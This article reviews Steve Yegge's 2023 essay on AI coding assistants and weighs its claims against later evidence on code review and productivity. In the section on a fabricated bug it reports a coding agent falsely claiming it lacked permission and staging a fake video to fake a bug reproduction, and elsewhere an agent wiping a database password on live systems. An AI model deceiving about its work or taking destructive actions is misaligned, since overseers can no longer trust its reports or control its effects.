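# Steve Yegge's "Cheating Is All You Need" (2023): its claims about AI coding assistants and how they held up

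## What Yegge wrote in March 2023 and who read it

*Cheating is All You Need* is an essay by the American software engineer Steve Yegge about programming with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text, including computer code, in answer to a prompt. He published it in March 2023 on the blog of Sourcegraph, a code search company where he was Head of Engineering. Yegge argues that LLMs will make programmers several times more productive, that engineers who doubt this are repeating an old mistake, and that the most successful products will be those that are best at finding the right code to give the model. The essay ends by presenting Cody, Sourcegraph's own AI coding assistant.

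### Yegge and Sourcegraph

Yegge had worked in the software industry for about thirty years by then. He joined Amazon in 1998, moved to Google in 2005 for 13 years, and then led engineering teams at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, until 2020. Programmers knew him mostly for his writing. His long, joking posts began as an internal blog at Amazon, and in 2011 he accidentally published a memo in which he told his Google colleagues how much better Amazon was at building platforms. In *The Full Circle of Developer Productivity with Steve Yegge*, Gergely Orosz describes his style as casual and funny, and says he wrote about topics that few others had covered candidly.

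Yegge had also started a project at Google called Grok (no relation to the later chatbot). It used compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, to get a precise map of how the parts of Google's code refer to one another, and supplied that map to editors and search tools. In *introducing steve yegge*, his post on joining Sourcegraph in autumn 2022, he wrote that the company had in effect built Grok for everyone else. By his own timeline, he remained Sourcegraph's Head of Engineering until February 2024, then worked there as an ordinary engineer until October 2025.

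### What programmers had to work with

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about ten weeks after Yegge started the job, and released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Programmers could paste code into a chat window or use a coding assistant, a tool, usually inside the code editor, that sends a request and some code to an LLM and returns the answer. The best-known assistant was GitHub's Copilot. On March 22, GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot would gain a chat interface and GPT-4.

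Much of the essay's argument depends on a limit these tools shared. An LLM reads text in tokens, which Yegge estimated at three to four characters each, and the number it can take in at once is limited by its context window. In March 2023 context windows ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so Yegge put the maximum at about 100,000 characters, which is 2,500 lines of code at 40 characters a line. He had written the year before that Google's code base ran to billions of lines. An assistant therefore has to choose what to show the model. Yegge calls the chosen text the "cheat sheet" and compares it to an index card that a student takes into an exam in place of the textbook. The title plays on this and on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs.

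### The argument in his order

Yegge opens by calling LLMs the biggest thing since the World Wide Web. He recalls that around 2003, he and other Amazon engineers were unimpressed by a demonstration of what became the company's cloud-computing business. He cites a poll inside Sourcegraph in which about two thirds of his colleagues were indifferent or negative about LLMs for coding, and answers them by having ChatGPT write a small program. Next, he rants against developers who say they cannot trust code from an LLM, arguing that nobody should trust any code, which is why programmers have reviewers and tests. He then calculates that if the LLM drafts 80% of the work and the programmer does the other 20%, the programmer is five times as productive.

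The later part is more technical. Yegge briefly covers the history of LLMs, explains what coding assistants do, and says a model can be given knowledge of private code either by training it further on that code or by using a search engine to fill the cheat sheet. Since all assistants work with similar models, editors and small context windows, he concludes that the winners will have a "data moat", by which he means access to data that others lack. He says Sourcegraph has spent ten years building the solution, and that Cody uses it.

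Sourcegraph's current page for *Cheating is all you need* no longer includes the post's bulleted lists, which contained the 80% and 20% figures used in the fivefold claim. An archived copy still has them.

### One program in Emacs Lisp

Weeks earlier, some developers had told Yegge they doubted ChatGPT could write working code at all. He tested it with Emacs, a text editor that users extend by writing small programs in its own language, Emacs Lisp. He asked for a command that would open a new buffer (a page of text), print the first paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and turn every word with an "i" in it red. He also told ChatGPT to leave out any explanation.

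ChatGPT returned seventeen lines, seven of which were text by Dickens. The program stores the paragraph, opens and clears the buffer, inserts the text and returns to the top. It then searches forward for the next word containing an "i", colours it red, and repeats until it finds no more. The search pattern contains an unnecessary but harmless backslash. Yegge pasted the code into Emacs unchanged, and it did what he had asked. He rated it "pretty decent", though not complicated. He had picked Emacs Lisp because he could try the result immediately and because he considered it a "corner case language", unusual enough to be somewhat difficult for the model.

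One working program refutes the claim that ChatGPT cannot write one, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT succeeds, since Yegge reports only one prompt and one result. The task also suited ChatGPT, because the program depends on no other code and a glance at the screen shows whether it works. Much professional programming consists of changing large existing systems. The demonstration doesn't address how little of such a system an LLM can take as input, which the essay discusses later.

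Emacs Lisp may not have made the task much harder. Few people write it, but decades of Emacs Lisp code are public, and the Dickens paragraph is one of the most familiar in English. Michael Tsai (2023), in a blog post also titled *Cheating Is All You Need*, quoted the essay alongside a finding by Horace He about Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Of the easiest problems there, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Horace He took this as strong evidence that the older problems had been in its training data. In Changelog's *Storytime with Steve Yegge*, a podcast interview from July 2023, one of the hosts said that the tools were not good with Elixir, the less common language he worked in. Still, it is unlikely that anyone had ever published a program to turn the i-words in Dickens red, so ChatGPT must at least have fitted familiar pieces to a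 new request.

### What he predicted

Under the jokes, Yegge makes a number of claims that later events could confirm or embarrass:

- Coding assistants are "imminent", and his readers "will use them this year", meaning 2023.
- The assistants will keep improving at "an astonishing rate". LLMs are no fad, as he says cryptocurrency was.
- For programmers, LLMs are the biggest thing since the integrated development environment (IDE, an editor with the programmer's other tools built in) and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and may eclipse both.
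- A programmer who uses an LLM can become five times as productive.
- No assistant can distinguish itself by its LLM, because the models are "all about the same", and competitors will copy one another's interfaces.
- All the winners in AI will have data moats. This goes for other trades too: in sales software, only Salesforce and a few other companies will stand out.
- Cody will grow into a "goliath", with a head start that Sourcegraph's rivals will find hard to close.

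His grounds for these claims differ. He calls the fivefold figure "back-of-envelope math", and he introduces the data moat by saying that it is hard to explain and that he is taking "the faith-based route". Seven weeks later, in *Cody is Cheating*, Yegge (2023) promised that Sourcegraph would "always be the leader" among coding assistants, but in the Changelog interview he was more cautious about adoption, saying it might take one year or five before everyone used such tools every ten minutes. That is a slower timetable than "this year", though it also sets a much higher bar for use.

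### The first readers

The essay reached Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site popular with programmers, on March 23, 2023, and received 405 points. It is the highest-scoring entry in Plushcap's *Sourcegraph on HN*, which lists the company's posts that have passed 100 points since 2022. The news of Yegge's hiring had received 171 points.

Several early readers took Yegge's enthusiasm as evidence. Hasnain (2023), in a note on *Cheating is All You Need* posted the next day, wrote that the essay was warming him to LLMs and that he was inclined to trust it because Yegge was usually a sceptic. Changelog, in a short news item also titled *Cheating is all you need*, wrote that Yegge's excitement probably means more than most people's because he had been at Amazon and Google when their most important infrastructure projects were demos on somebody's laptop. His record is a reasonable ground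 for reading the essay, but it doesn't support the fivefold figure or the data moat, and Changelog gave no opinion on either.

Other readers discussed the essay's claims. Tsai, who credits Hacker News and Mastodon for the link, published his extracts on April 26 alongside other people's accounts of using LLMs. One was from the developer Francisco Tolmasky, who seldom asked ChatGPT for code and mostly used it to think through design and naming. A commenter on Tsai's page consulted several LLMs hundreds of times a day but still wrote the code himself, because he then understood it fully and avoided bugs he would not have known to look for. He thought this was about as fast as having the LLM write everything and then correcting it. Yegge's calculation attributes the gain to having the LLM write code, but if the commenter was right, the gain comes from other uses. Matt Birchler, who found the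 essay through Tsai, wrote *Mostly Correct is Still Useful* on his blog Birchtree, agreeing with the passage on trust. He wrote that people make mistakes too and companies already have systems to catch them, but that it would be dangerous to release an LLM's code without checking and testing it.

Hostile reactions are less well documented. Yegge told Changelog about a Hacker News comment, perhaps from the discussion of his own essay, whose writer couldn't wait for LLMs to go away so that everyone could get back to work. He found it funny. In *Cody is Cheating*, he wrote that the essay had produced "plenty of both excitement and confusion".

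This evidence shows only that the post was well received among programmers who follow Hacker News and one another's blogs. Points are votes, so they don't show how many people read the essay. Of these readers, only Hasnain reports that it shifted his opinion.

### What Sourcegraph stood to gain

Hasnain's reason for trusting Yegge leaves out Yegge's job at Sourcegraph, which stood to profit if readers believed him. When he joined the company, Yegge announced that he would be "generating a lot of hype" around its code intelligence platform. The essay, written five months later, ends by recommending a product built on that platform. It also credits Sourcegraph with an "absolutely unfair advantage" and invites readers to apply for jobs there, including Head of AI.

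Yegge is open about his commercial interest. Near the top of the post he warns of "a product plug and some recruiting stuff" at the end, and says that more than 80% of the text is about LLMs and the reader. In the May sequel he predicts that LLMs will become cheap and names the winners as "conveniently, me, me, and me". Readers can also check much of the argument without trusting him. Anyone with ChatGPT could repeat the Emacs prompt, the post shows the fivefold calculation, and the size of context windows was public knowledge.

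This defence works better for the claims about LLMs than for the claims about search. The plug starts earlier than the warning suggests, because Yegge calls coding assistants a "Search Problem" before he introduces Cody, and that premise makes a search company look like the natural winner. There is no reason to think he was insincere, since he had been building code indexes since 2008, long before he joined Sourcegraph. But he doesn't compare Cody with any rival, or show an LLM answering the same question with and without Sourcegraph's search. His closest evidence is a message from a colleague, Dominic Cooney, who reported that many of the bad ratings from users were for answers in which the LLM responded that it lacked context.

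Yegge also slightly overstated Cody's availability. He wrote that readers could try it "right now", unlike some vague "vision for the future of AI", a phrase that was probably a dig at GitHub's announcement. In July he told Changelog that Sourcegraph had only just released the first version that anybody could use, and that it made "a fair number of mistakes".

In an author's note on the personal website he set up in 2026, Yegge writes that he had thought *Cheating Is All You Need* "wouldn't hold up well" because of its age, but that it is still relevant to sceptics. Below the note, a longer machine-written section headed "AI Notes" includes claims that the essay anticipated later methods of supplying LLMs with context and that the industry picked up the term "data moat" from it, with no evidence for either.

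## Were the sceptics repeating an old mistake?

### The demonstration at Amazon

Around 2003, two Amazon engineers, Ruben Ortega and Al Vermeulen, showed colleagues in their department that one program could call another by requesting a web address. Yegge and many others saw no point in it, because the web wasn't designed for this and they expected it to be slower than CORBA, the system Amazon's programs then used to call one another. The idea grew into Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Yegge also sold his Amazon shares, which would have been worth $130 million by 2023, in about 2004 because he doubted the company would get very big.

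He tells these stories because he saw the same reaction around him in 2023. In a company poll, two thirds of Sourcegraph's staff chose "negative" or "Meh" to describe their view of LLMs for coding, and Yegge suspected that the rest of the industry felt similarly.

The comparison has some merit. The Amazon engineers raised reasonable objections, but they compared a first version with CORBA at the job CORBA already did, and never asked what other people might build on the new technology. A programmer who dismissed LLMs in 2023 because ChatGPT had botched a function was judging in the same way. Trying an LLM also took only an afternoon, and a programmer who ignored an important one could lose much more than that.

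Still, every example in the essay is a success. Chat in the browser began in 2005 with two engineers passing messages back and forth, and Yegge saw Kubernetes, now a standard system for running software across many machines, when it was a demo on a laptop. These examples show that important technologies start small, but so does nearly everything else. Judging whether the sceptics were foolish requires knowing how often a demo that engineers dismiss turns out to matter. If Amazon's staff had seen fifty demos in a year and only the one that became AWS mattered, dismissing a demo would have been right 98% of the time. Yegge partly concedes this when he calls scepticism "a survival skill", and he supplies a possible counterexample when he has his colleagues ask whether LLMs are "another crypto".

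The poll also doesn't show that his colleagues were making the AWS mistake. Yegge doesn't say how many people answered or what their reasons were, and "Meh" could have come from someone who had used ChatGPT for a month and found it mediocre.

Yegge's best reply to the sceptics is to point to what the model could already do, rather than to precedent. He cites the Emacs program and somebody who photographed a product description on a napkin and got a working web app from GPT-4. But the dispute is then about how good the code was.

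### How good the code was

Horace He's test from March 2023, in which GPT-4 solved old Codeforces problems but no recent ones, gave the sceptics some support. The test used only twenty problems, but larger tests also found that GPT-4's success rate dropped steeply, at every level of difficulty, on problems published after September 2021. If the model was partly reproducing solutions from its training data, its results on old problems overstated what it could do with a company's private code, which was not in that data. But contest problems require a clever method, while much everyday programming combines familiar pieces, so a model that does badly on new contest problems can still be useful for everyday work.

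In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that calling LLM code garbage was "entirely correct" in 2023 and for most of 2024. He wrote that it stopped being correct in 2025, although one "could be forgiven" for still holding that view. He credits the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training process rewards successful attempts. This suits code because a computer can check whether a program works. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, the share of his code that he wrote by hand fell below 10%. Willison presents this as his own judgment, based on his own use.

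If Willison is right, Yegge's colleagues were correct about the code that AI assistants wrote at the time, but wrong if they expected it not to improve. That is close to what happened at Amazon, so the precedent held in this respect. But the improvement took about two years, whereas Yegge had told his readers that the historic change was happening "right now".

In July 2024, Willison was trying out Yegge's method of having an LLM type most of the code under a programmer's direction, and found it surprisingly effective on small projects. Yet by his own later account, LLMs still wrote garbage at that time. Both judgments can be true if poor code is useful to somebody who checks and corrects it, which is also what Yegge's argument about trust depends on.

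### "Don't. Trust. Anything!"

Developers had told Yegge that they couldn't trust an LLM's code because it might have bugs. He answered that they couldn't trust code from Stack Overflow, from elsewhere in their own company, or from their own careful work either. He argued that software engineering exists because no code can be trusted. Companies put every change through reviewers, automated tests, security scanners and staging environments (copies of the live system for trial runs), whoever wrote it. On his view, it makes no sense to reject code because of its author, and checks too weak to catch an LLM's mistakes were already too weak to catch a colleague's.

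The sceptics' best answer is that checking takes time and reviewers can only do so much of it. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, ten of them contain a serious bug, and the checks catch nine of the ten. One bug reaches users. If an LLM that makes errors no more often than a person lets the team make 300 changes, three bugs get through, provided the reviewers check triple the load just as well. If they hurry and catch only seven in ten, nine get through. In *Balancing AI tensions*, an article from Google's DORA research programme, Jessica Baolin and Harvey report that engineers often spend the time they save on writing code on auditing and verifying it.

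LLM errors can also be hard to spot. Reviewers use rough signs of care, such as clear names and good documentation, to decide which code to check closely, and LLMs produce these signs whether or not the code is right. In a report that Willison quoted in November 2026, Kyle Kingsbury, who tests databases, wrote that the signs of a mature system are "now easier to counterfeit".

Finally, an author who understands the code can check it better. The commenter on Michael Tsai's blog who preferred to write his own code gave this reason in 2023. It matters more with coding agents, which are LLMs that search files, edit code and run tests in a loop with little human direction. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani explains that a reviewer normally checks a colleague's reasoning, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change is ready. He quotes a developer who felt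 like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani thinks better tools can fix much of this, for instance by having agents record what they tried and ruled out.

Yegge is right that no code deserves complete trust. But reviewers trust some code more than other code, and they use that to decide how long to spend checking it.

### Yegge stops reading the code

Yegge's 2023 list of reasons why programmers don't need to trust code began with reviewers. In mid-2024 he was still telling programmers to get much more serious about testing and reviewing. In a July 2025 post that Willison quoted, he described giving a coding agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, where it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid". Code review would not have helped, because the agent acted directly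 on the live systems.

By early 2026 his advice had changed. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, he called code "a liquid" that you spray through hoses and don't look at, and compared a programmer who reads it to a racing driver who has parked to inspect the engine. He said those who objected were in denial, the first phase of grief, and called Hacker News the home of "the new Amish". His 2023 accusation that sceptics were repeating a mistake he had made himself could at least be tested against other cases, but attributing their objections to grief doesn't address whether the code is any good.

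Then in August, in *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) forecast that human code review would be "completely done and gone" by 2027, and that until then only SOC 2, a standard for security audits, would keep it alive. He says he is working about 12 months ahead of everybody else, mostly on Wyvern, an online game he began in 1996 and now develops with large numbers of agents. Osmani argues that the amount of review should depend on what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be used and how many people have to understand it. Wyvern has lasted a long time, but a bad change to it annoys some players, and Yegge answers to nobody else for it. A team that runs a payments system therefore can't conclude much from his experience.

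His forecast also removes human review, which his original argument partly relied on. Tests and other automated checks would then have to catch what reviewers used to catch. So the disagreement is about whether automated checking can keep up with the code that agents produce.

### A fabricated bug, and a case for testing by machine

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes what can happen when an agent checks its own work. In mid-2025 he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named some changes that could not be responsible, then a plausible one, and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video from the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission to provide one, and instead produced a convincing-looking video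 in which the feature worked before the change and failed afterwards. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

Yegge's rule against trusting anything covers this case if it also applies to the tests and the evidence. Luu began using agents more and did not conclude that people should read more code. He is comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed if the testing is good enough.

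Luu's standard for "good enough" comes from Centaur, a processor design company where he spent the first decade of his career. Centaur had no code review by default and almost no hand-written tests. It relied on randomised testing, also called fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for any that make the product misbehave. About 1,000 machines ran constantly for 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Four fifths of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated old ones. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and estimates that testing took 55% of its effort. A company can buy more machines as its agents write more code, but it can't make its reviewers read faster. Luu answers the objection that processors are a special case by saying that he has since tried the method on every kind of software that people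 told him it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time.

Few software companies test like this, and agents don't do it unprompted. Luu reports that people who care about testing consider the tests LLMs write by default worthless or marginally useful. As of June 2026, a fuzzer written by a leading LLM would find real bugs in most projects within minutes, but would miss basic cases that a fuzzer hastily written by a person would cover. He has not found a way for agents to keep improving their own tests without outside feedback. At his employer, a person still reviews every fix from the system he built to turn customer complaints into code changes.

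### Defects and review load in 2026

Another way to automate the checking is to have LLMs review the code. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), each of which had introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. The best systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found the known bug about a third of the time. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found it in only 8.1% of cases, even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a team could like the tool while it missed nearly all of these bugs. Stronger models were available by the time the results came out in November. The projects had merged all 174 changes, so any human reviewers had missed these bugs or let them through. A tool that catches a third of the bugs people miss is worth using alongside human reviewers, but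 the benchmark can't show how well it would replace them, because it leaves out the bugs they caught.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens to review. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a business software company that had told its engineers to double their output of pull requests with AI. Compared with early 2025, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

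| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For Yegge's forecast to come true, the 68% would have to fall to zero within about a year and a half, and this company was keener on AI than most. But the change is in the direction he predicted, and the drop in quality that the sceptics would expect did not show up. The company undid merged changes no more often than before, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. Hao He and colleagues warn that these measures miss production incidents and code that is merely hard to maintain.

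Public projects give a similarly mixed picture. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reversed 11.5% of human changes within 90 days of merging them, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Warning signs of security flaws, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. But people chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have given them easier ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that bug fixes became a larger share of all changes in 18 of 20 projects that adopted Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Yet when a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file only a third as often as its share of the work would predict. One explanation is that people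 were using the agent to fix old bugs.

The worst numbers come from Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use, and found that production incidents per pull request were 243% higher in the high-use quarters. In newer data, reported in Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), the increase was only 14.5%, although bugs per pull request were up 43.9% and merges without any review were up 76.3%. Faros concludes that quality per change is stabilising, but such a large difference between two reports in the same year may also mean that the measure is unreliable. And since AI use mostly rose over time, the first comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at these companies.

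Automated review can also increase the workload it is meant to reduce. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Pull requests from people got through review faster, but more pull requests arrived, and maintainers still had to approve each one, so they ended up with more work. People later submitted fewer pull requests, but the increase from automated accounts persisted, and pull requests from those accounts took longer to review and merge.

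## Did programming become five times faster?

### What the calculation leaves out

Yegge gets his fivefold figure by supposing that the LLM's draft is "80% complete/correct", which leaves the programmer a fifth of the work. This leaves out the time spent describing the task and reading and testing the draft. It also assumes that the last fifth is no harder than the rest. If a task takes ten hours by hand, and the LLM gets wrong an awkward case that accounts for five of them, the programmer is at best twice as fast, even if four fifths of the lines need no changes. The wrong fifth of a draft that is 80% correct is also usually harder to find than the missing fifth of one that is 80% complete. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration, according to Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools.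 Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

Writing code is also only part of the job. Programmers attend meetings, design systems and review one another's changes, and Dubach puts coding at 25 to 35% of the work. If a programmer codes for 30 of every 100 hours and coding becomes five times faster, those 30 hours shrink to 6, and the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 1.32. If checking the drafts takes another 15% of the original coding time, the speedup falls to 1/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.35), or about 1.24. Even an LLM that wrote perfect code instantly would raise the speedup to only 1/0.70, or about 1.43.

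### Why agents could do better

That limit of 1.43 assumes that the other 70 hours don't change and that the programmer waits while the LLM works. Coding agents weaken both assumptions, because they can take over whole tasks, including documentation and tests, and several can run at once.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, quote a senior Microsoft engineer whose coding assignments often needed five to ten prompts to clarify the task and several more to report errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so an assignment could easily last two hours, which may be no quicker than writing the code by hand. But the engineer spent most of that time in meetings or reviewing other people's designs, a gain that the assignment's elapsed time doesn't capture.

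Agents also make some work worthwhile that nobody would have done before. Another Microsoft developer used one to split a huge test project into five files, a change the developer "never would have taken on in the past". This benefit is hard to express as speed. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would take three hours by hand, the programmer appears to have worked 18 times faster. But a programmer who would never have spent three hours on the chart has not saved three hours. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this as a reason why comparisons with the time needed "without AI" overstate productivity gains.

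The same problem affects one of the few estimates that reach Yegge's figure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 records of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. It had an LLM estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time the staff had spent. By this measure, they were between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the tasks where they used the agent. The analyst calls these figures a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The figures still make it plausible that a skilled user now finishes some tasks five times faster, but they don't show that anyone gets five times as much done in a working week.

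### What the trials measured

Randomised trials compare similar tasks or people with and without AI, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. Sida Peng and colleagues published the best-known early trial a month before Yegge's essay. They had 95 freelance programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The Copilot group therefore took 55.8% less time, which made it about 2.3 times as fast. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) mistakenly gives 55.8% as the increase in productivity.

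The task favored the tool because it was small and self-contained, came with automatic tests, and probably resembled a good deal of code in the training data. In three later field experiments, Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, and those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most.

Both results are far below fivefold. They don't quite test Yegge's claim, because they come from an autocomplete tool, while he was excited about GPT-4 in a chat window. But he had no measurements of his own, and nothing from that period suggests that programming was five times faster in 2023 except on occasional well-suited tasks, such as his Emacs program.

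METR's first trial is better known because AI slowed the developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

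Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. This error matters for Yegge's claim because much of the evidence for very large gains is programmers' own reports of how fast they feel.

The slowdown is now in the past. Dubach reports that, by METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete half of those that take about 12 hours, and stronger models have followed.

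METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point towards a speedup:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 times |
| New | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 times |

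Both intervals include zero effect. Even at the most favourable end, the returning developers would take 38% less time, making them only 1.6 times as fast.

However, the trial probably underestimates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, a tenfold gain. Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025, and is changing the trial's design.

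*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much such omissions might matter. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, and around 20 or 25% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. The trial therefore shows little sign of a fivefold gain for the developers and tasks METR observed, but it can't rule one out for those it missed. No newer randomised trial seems to have settled the question, and the evidence on the agents of 2026 is mostly observational.

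### From lines of code to finished software

Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when many of them started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that run in a text terminal. They used the pull requests of engineers who had adopted neither tool to estimate how many the adopters would have merged without the agents. Adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase had not clearly faded by the end of April. A separate analysis compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they used none, though their work may have been easier in the weeks of heavy use.

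Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is a gain over programming with some AI. Compounding it with the 26% gain from Cui and colleagues' experiments gives roughly 1.6 times the output of programming by hand. This estimate crudely combines different measures, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about three to match Yegge's figure. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, so they had no obvious reason to understate the gain.

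Pull requests rose much more at the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, but its engineers had a target to meet and could have met it by splitting one change into several pull requests.

The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the programmer, then agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, since many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. For developers who had adopted all of these tools, they estimated the following increases:

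| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Yegge's claim was far too cautious if measured by lines of code, but users benefit from releases, which rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means roughly that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, developers would shift the mix towards AI by only 2.5%. More code is therefore little use without more people to review, combine and release it, and even unlimited code would raise final output by a limited amount. The imaginary programmer who could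 never get past 1.43 faces a simpler version of this limit.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves. A developer may also start using an agent just as a busy project begins, so the researchers tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

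Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, interprets the volume of code more favourably. Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, but the GitHub results give reason to doubt this, because lines of code have grown much more than releases.

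Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 indicators of productivity across the research on coding assistants. A typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help but that the evidence supports no simple answer that applies everywhere. None of the company-wide evidence comes close to showing a fivefold gain in finished software, so Yegge's figure remains unsupported for whole organisations.

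### Two figures from November 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

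These rates don't measure how much faster people work with the agents. Suppose a researcher hands over 100 equally long tasks, the agents finish 46 without taking any human time, and the researcher does the other 54 from scratch. The work then goes about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). Checking the 46 successes would lower that figure, while useful fragments from the failures would raise it. The speedup also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day.

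The other figure covers the whole American economy. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. We can learn very little about programmers from this, because they are a small part of the workforce. If they did 2% of the country's work and became 25% more productive in a year, they would add about half a percentage point, which other changes in the economy could easily hide. Software written by programmers in other industries may also take years to raise output.

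### Did everyone use them "this year"?

Yegge promised his readers that they would use coding assistants in 2023. In May of that year, Stack Overflow's annual survey found that 44% of respondents used AI tools in their development work and another 26% planned to do so soon. A year later, 62% used them. The share among all programmers therefore probably passed 50% around the end of 2023, so Yegge was slightly early about the profession but perhaps right about his own readers. Dubach put the share at 93% by early 2026.

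Programmers' opinion of the tools fell even as they used them more. According to Dubach, favourable views in the Stack Overflow survey fell from 70% to 60% in 2025, and 46% of developers said they didn't trust the tools' output.

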